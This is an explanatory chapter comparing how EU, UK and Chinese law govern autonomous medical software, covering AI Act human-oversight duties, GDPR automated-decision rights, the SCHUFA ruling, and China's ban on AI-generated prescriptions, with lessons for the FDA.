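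## Rules on automated medical decisions in Europe, the United Kingdom and China

American regulators mostly decide product by product how much human review medical software needs, and courts consider the question again after someone has been hurt. Lawmakers elsewhere have written more general rules, of three kinds. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk software so that people can oversee it. European and British data protection law gives people rights against decisions that software makes alone. China forbids certain acts, including using AI to generate prescriptions automatically.

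### How EU device law and the AI Act combine

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers a device's safety and clinical performance. Makers of all but the simplest devices need a certificate from a *notified body*, an organization that a member state has authorized to check products. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties on data quality, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk.

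*MDCG 2025-6* (2025), non-binding guidance from national regulators in the Medical Device Coordination Group, explains how the AI Act and the MDR fit together. An AI device is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it and the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it. That covers every AI device in Class IIa or above, including ChestLink, Vara's mammogram software and DERM, but not most Class I devices. The AI Act does not change a device's class under the MDR, and the maker can put the paperwork for both laws in one file.

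Devices that hospitals build for their own use under the MDR's in-house exemption also fall outside the high-risk category. Europe therefore already treats such software separately, somewhat as Gottlieb wants Congress to do. This raises the same worry about hospitals judging their own work.

Software with fixed rules may fall outside the AI Act for a different reason. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A dose calculator like UpDoc's applies rules that people wrote, so it arguably does not infer, but a speech recognizer attached to it would. The MDR applies to both the calculator and the speech recognizer.

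### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's rule on oversight as it has stood since July 2026. The provider, usually the manufacturer, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
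- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each medical decision before it takes effect. Lawmakers did include such a requirement in the same article for organizations that use AI to identify people remotely from their faces or other features. These organizations generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Because medicine has no equivalent rule, a human on the loop can satisfy Article 14 if that person can actually intervene.

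The Medical Device Coordination Group says the software of a highly autonomous surgical device should not let a person interrupt a critical part of an operation if that would leave the patient at risk. It treats human oversight as one way to reduce risk. A manufacturer should first make the design safe, then add protections such as alarms, and rely on information and warnings only for the risks that remain.

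The power to reverse a decision is hard to provide when the decision takes effect quickly. If software sends a renewal to the pharmacy at 9:00 and the patient collects the tablets at 9:20, a supervisor who checks the list at noon can reverse very little. The maker could design the software to hold non-urgent orders for a few hours and show the supervisor the unusual ones first. Article 14 doesn't prescribe a delay or limit the number of cases one person may oversee, but oversight would be hard to call effective if every intervention came too late.

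Article 26 also requires the hospital or clinic that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This comes closer to the conditions for useful review than most American rules do. The requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part, because planted errors misled the physicians in the Pakistani experiment despite their training.

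### When these duties apply, and whether they will last

For medical devices, none of these oversight duties applies yet. The EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets these dates:

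| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already covers them |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties begin for stand-alone systems, such as software that judges who is eligible for public health services |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices, a year later than first planned |

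Under Article 111, a device already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its maker later changes the design significantly. An autonomous product that reaches the market in 2027 and hardly changes could remain exempt from Article 14 for years.

The Commission can limit a duty only where device law protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. Article 14 is one of the duties it may limit. But the Medical Device Coordination Group notes that device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI, so it would be hard to argue that the MDR already contains an equivalent.

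Industry wanted much more, and MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* argues that the MDR is already rigorous and that a second set of duties adds cost and delay without making devices safer. The European Parliament had proposed moving devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B, and Article 14 is not among them. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the final compromise kept devices in Section A. Makers will have to satisfy both laws unless the Commission limits some of the duties.

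The same move is still proposed in a different bill, the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR, which would put devices in Section B. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) explains that AI devices would no longer have to meet the high-risk requirements, though the Commission could add specific rules later. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to the move when Parliament's committees suggested it for the AI amendments, because nothing guaranteed when those later rules would arrive or what they would cover.

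In June 2026 several governments supported limiting the AI Act's application to devices, and some wanted to strengthen the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements within device law, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Parliament's health committee has since approved a version of the revision that largely keeps the Commission's text (RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organizations, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, though its members have a commercial interest in those checks. On December 8, 2026, the member states' health ministers reached a political agreement on the revision (Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement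 on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO*, 2026). Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

If the final law moves devices to Section B before August 2028, Article 14 may never apply directly to a medical device. A company designing an autonomous product now would still be wise to build in a stop function and a way to reverse decisions, since the MDR already requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible.

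### The right not to face a purely automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act do not change its rule on automated decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's highest court treats this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains.

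A refusal to renew a heart drug clearly has a significant effect on the patient. The effect of an approval is less obvious because she gets what she asked for, but a wrong approval can put her in hospital, so a clinic would be unwise to assume that approvals fall outside the article.

Software may decide alone only when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

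Health data is subject to a stricter rule. Even when one of the exceptions applies, a solely automated decision may use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Necessity for a contract is therefore not enough, and neither is the need to provide care, the ground on which clinics usually process medical records. A clinic can rely on that ground to let software read a record and advise a doctor, but it needs explicit consent or such a law before the software may make the decision alone.

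Consent must be freely given, so the clinic must offer patients who decline the software a workable way to get a decision from a person. A national parliament could instead pass a law authorizing an automated renewal service, with safeguards. That would resemble Utah's pilots, except that a legislature would have approved the particular service.

Patients can also ask how a decision was made. The EU's highest court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The AI Act also gives a right to an explanation, but only for the stand-alone high-risk systems it lists, so patients affected by most medical devices have to rely on the GDPR.

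### SCHUFA and the nominal human decision

The *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 makes it risky for a company to try to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision.

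The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges reasoned that the law would have a gap if only the lender's final step counted, because the agency would escape Article 22 and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

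Suppose a company's software rates each renewal request as safe or unsafe, and a clinic's physician confirms 9,990 of 10,000 ratings, spending about eight seconds on each. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the rating itself may count as the decision, in which case the physician's confirmation would not take it outside Article 22.

The comparison with *SCHUFA* is limited because that case involved two separate companies and a loan, and the court did not define how much reliance is too much. When a clinic both runs the software and employs the physician, a judge could ask more directly whether the physician really took part in the decision. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token review does not count.

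A high rate of agreement with the software should not be enough to show that a physician's review is a formality, since a careful physician will agree with accurate software most of the time. A review time of eight seconds per case is better evidence, especially if the clinic's logs show that the physician never opened the record. The FDA's test for decision support depends mainly on what the maker intends and enables, whereas the test in *SCHUFA* depends on what the recipient of the score does with it. European law is therefore better equipped to deal with physicians who sign off on the software's output without adding any judgment of their own.

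### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, the part on automated decisions, with four new articles. These have been in force since February 2026. Companies may now use software alone to make most kinds of significant decision, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

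The change affects medicine much less, because decisions that use health data remain subject to restrictions close to the EU's. Such a decision requires either the patient's explicit consent or a substantial public interest in using the data. In the second case, the decision must also be necessary for a contract or required or authorized by law.

The Act also defines a decision as "solely" automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. A physician's eight-second click probably would not count, but regulations could clarify the standard or make it more lenient. British courts may consider *SCHUFA* but do not have to follow it, because the EU's court decided it after the UK had left.

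The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs a testing program called the AI Airlock. Since 2024, small groups of companies have worked with the agency, the health service and other experts on problems that existing rules handle badly, such as language models inventing statements, explaining AI output, and monitoring products after release. The MHRA calls the program a sandbox, but unlike Utah's, it does not authorize products or suspend the law for participants. The agency learns what evidence to ask for, and companies still have to meet the ordinary requirements before selling their devices.

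In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new framework, with recommendations planned for 2026. In its call for evidence, the commission asked, among other things, how companies, health care organizations and individual clinicians should share responsibility. It can consider device approval and liability together, which American agencies rarely do. But it can only advise, and changing who may prescribe or who pays for injuries would need new legislation or court decisions.

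### China's ban on automatic prescriptions

In 2022, China's National Health Commission and the national authority for traditional medicine issued trial rules on supervising online medical care. Article 21 requires the treating doctor to issue prescriptions personally and strictly forbids using "artificial intelligence and the like" to generate them automatically. It also forbids supplying a drug before the doctor has prescribed it. Another article bars AI software from posing as a doctor or replacing one in providing care.

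The ban applies to medical institutions that treat patients online. It covers renewals directly, because Chinese rules allow online treatment mainly for follow-up of common and chronic diseases that another doctor has already diagnosed. Outside online care, general prescribing rules require a qualified doctor to write and sign prescriptions, so software could not prescribe alone in a hospital clinic either.

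The wording is less clear about whether software may draft a prescription for a doctor to check. A strict reading of "generate" would forbid this. If the word is read together with the treating doctor's duty, the rule forbids only prescriptions that no doctor really decided on. The second reading fits Chinese policy better, because the government also promotes AI that assists doctors and wants nearly all primary care facilities to have it by 2030. A platform whose doctors approve drafts in a few seconds would be taking a risk under either reading.

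The ban does not extend to every autonomous function. For example, it does not specifically cover software that reads eye photographs, which would come under China's device rules and the more general ban on replacing doctors. China's 2021 personal information law also gives people rights similar to those in Europe. They can demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them and refuse a decision made only by automated means.

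A flat ban is easy to understand, and a company cannot bargain over it. Its drawback is that it applies even if evidence shows the software is accurate, so a program that made one error in 100,000 renewals would be as unlawful as one that made an error in every ten.

### One renewal under three systems

A woman with stable blood pressure asks an app for another 90 days of lisinopril. The software checks her record and sends the order to a pharmacy without a clinician's approval.

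| | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software as a product | Needs a device certificate; oversight duties due in August 2028 | Must meet device rules; the AI Airlock waives none | Device registration would not make the prescription lawful |
| The decision about her | Needs her explicit consent or a specific law | Nearly the same | She may refuse a purely automated decision |
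| The prescription | Must come from a professional entitled to prescribe under national law | Must come from an authorized prescriber | Must come from the treating doctor personally |

In all three places, prescription rules prevent software from renewing a prescription on its own. Neither the EU's device law nor its data protection law requires a doctor to approve the renewal, but under an EU directive on cross-border care, a prescription must by definition be issued by a legally entitled health professional. Member states decide who those professionals are. British medicines law allows only listed professions to prescribe, which excludes software.

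The company could redesign the service so that a doctor decides further in advance. In England, a doctor can authorize repeat supplies for up to a year, and a pharmacist checks with the patient before handing over each one. Software could ask about side effects, look for a recent potassium test and stop the next supply if it finds a problem. It would be making a narrower decision within the doctor's prescription, much as UpDoc does with insulin. The clinic would still need the patient's explicit consent if the software alone could stop her supply.

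China allows less automation. Its rules on long-term prescriptions limit a stable patient to 12 weeks of medicine at a time, so each patient needs about five prescriptions a year, all from a doctor. For 10,000 such patients, issuing 50,000 prescriptions at two minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time doctor. A city hospital can provide that doctor, but a rural clinic may not be able to. If doctors spent only ten seconds on each prescription, the work would take about 140 hours, but the ban on automated prescribing would protect patients much less than its wording suggests.

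The three techniques also protect against different failures. If an update stops the software from reading potassium results, an overseer with a stop button can protect everyone who has not yet received a prescription. The woman's right to contest the decision does little for her, because she got the tablets she wanted. A ban prevents both kinds of software error but exposes patients to the doctor's errors and to any delay caused by the doctor's workload.

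### What the FDA could copy

The FDA could adopt most of Article 14 under current law, one type of device at a time. A special control could require a display of recent decisions, a way to cancel them before they take effect, a stop function that leaves patients safe, and tests of whether supervisors notice planted errors. The tests would improve on the European text, which requires that people be able to oversee a system but sets no standard for how well they do it. The control could also require devices to block dangerous interruptions, as in the surgical example.

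The European rule that hospitals must assign competent overseers with real authority is harder for the United States to copy, because the FDA does not control hospital staffing. Medicare could make this duty a condition of hospitals' participation in the program, and states could require it through hospital licensing. Congress would need to pass a statute to extend the duty to everyone who uses clinical AI, including companies that treat patients only by phone.

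A right like the GDPR's would also need legislation. The FDA could require individual products to give patients access to a clinician if the products would be unsafe without it. It cannot give patients a right they can enforce against their clinic, or require consent for decision support that Congress has excluded from the agency's authority. Congress could create such a right for all significant medical decisions, and a state could do so within its borders. Any such law should also adopt the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, or a clinic could avoid the law by having a physician sign decisions without reading them.

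The FDA could come close to China's rule for a single type of product by banning autonomous prescribing as an intended use. It could not impose that ban merely on the principle that people should prescribe, but Congress could. State licensing law and the federal rule on dispensing already put the United States closer to China's position than Utah's pilots make it seem.

The British programs would be the easiest to copy. A U.S. version of the AI Airlock would not require the FDA to waive any rules, and the agency already has a digital health advisory committee that could hear evidence on autonomous functions. The agency could invite state medical boards, Medicare officials and malpractice insurers to the same meetings, although none of them would have to act on the committee's advice.
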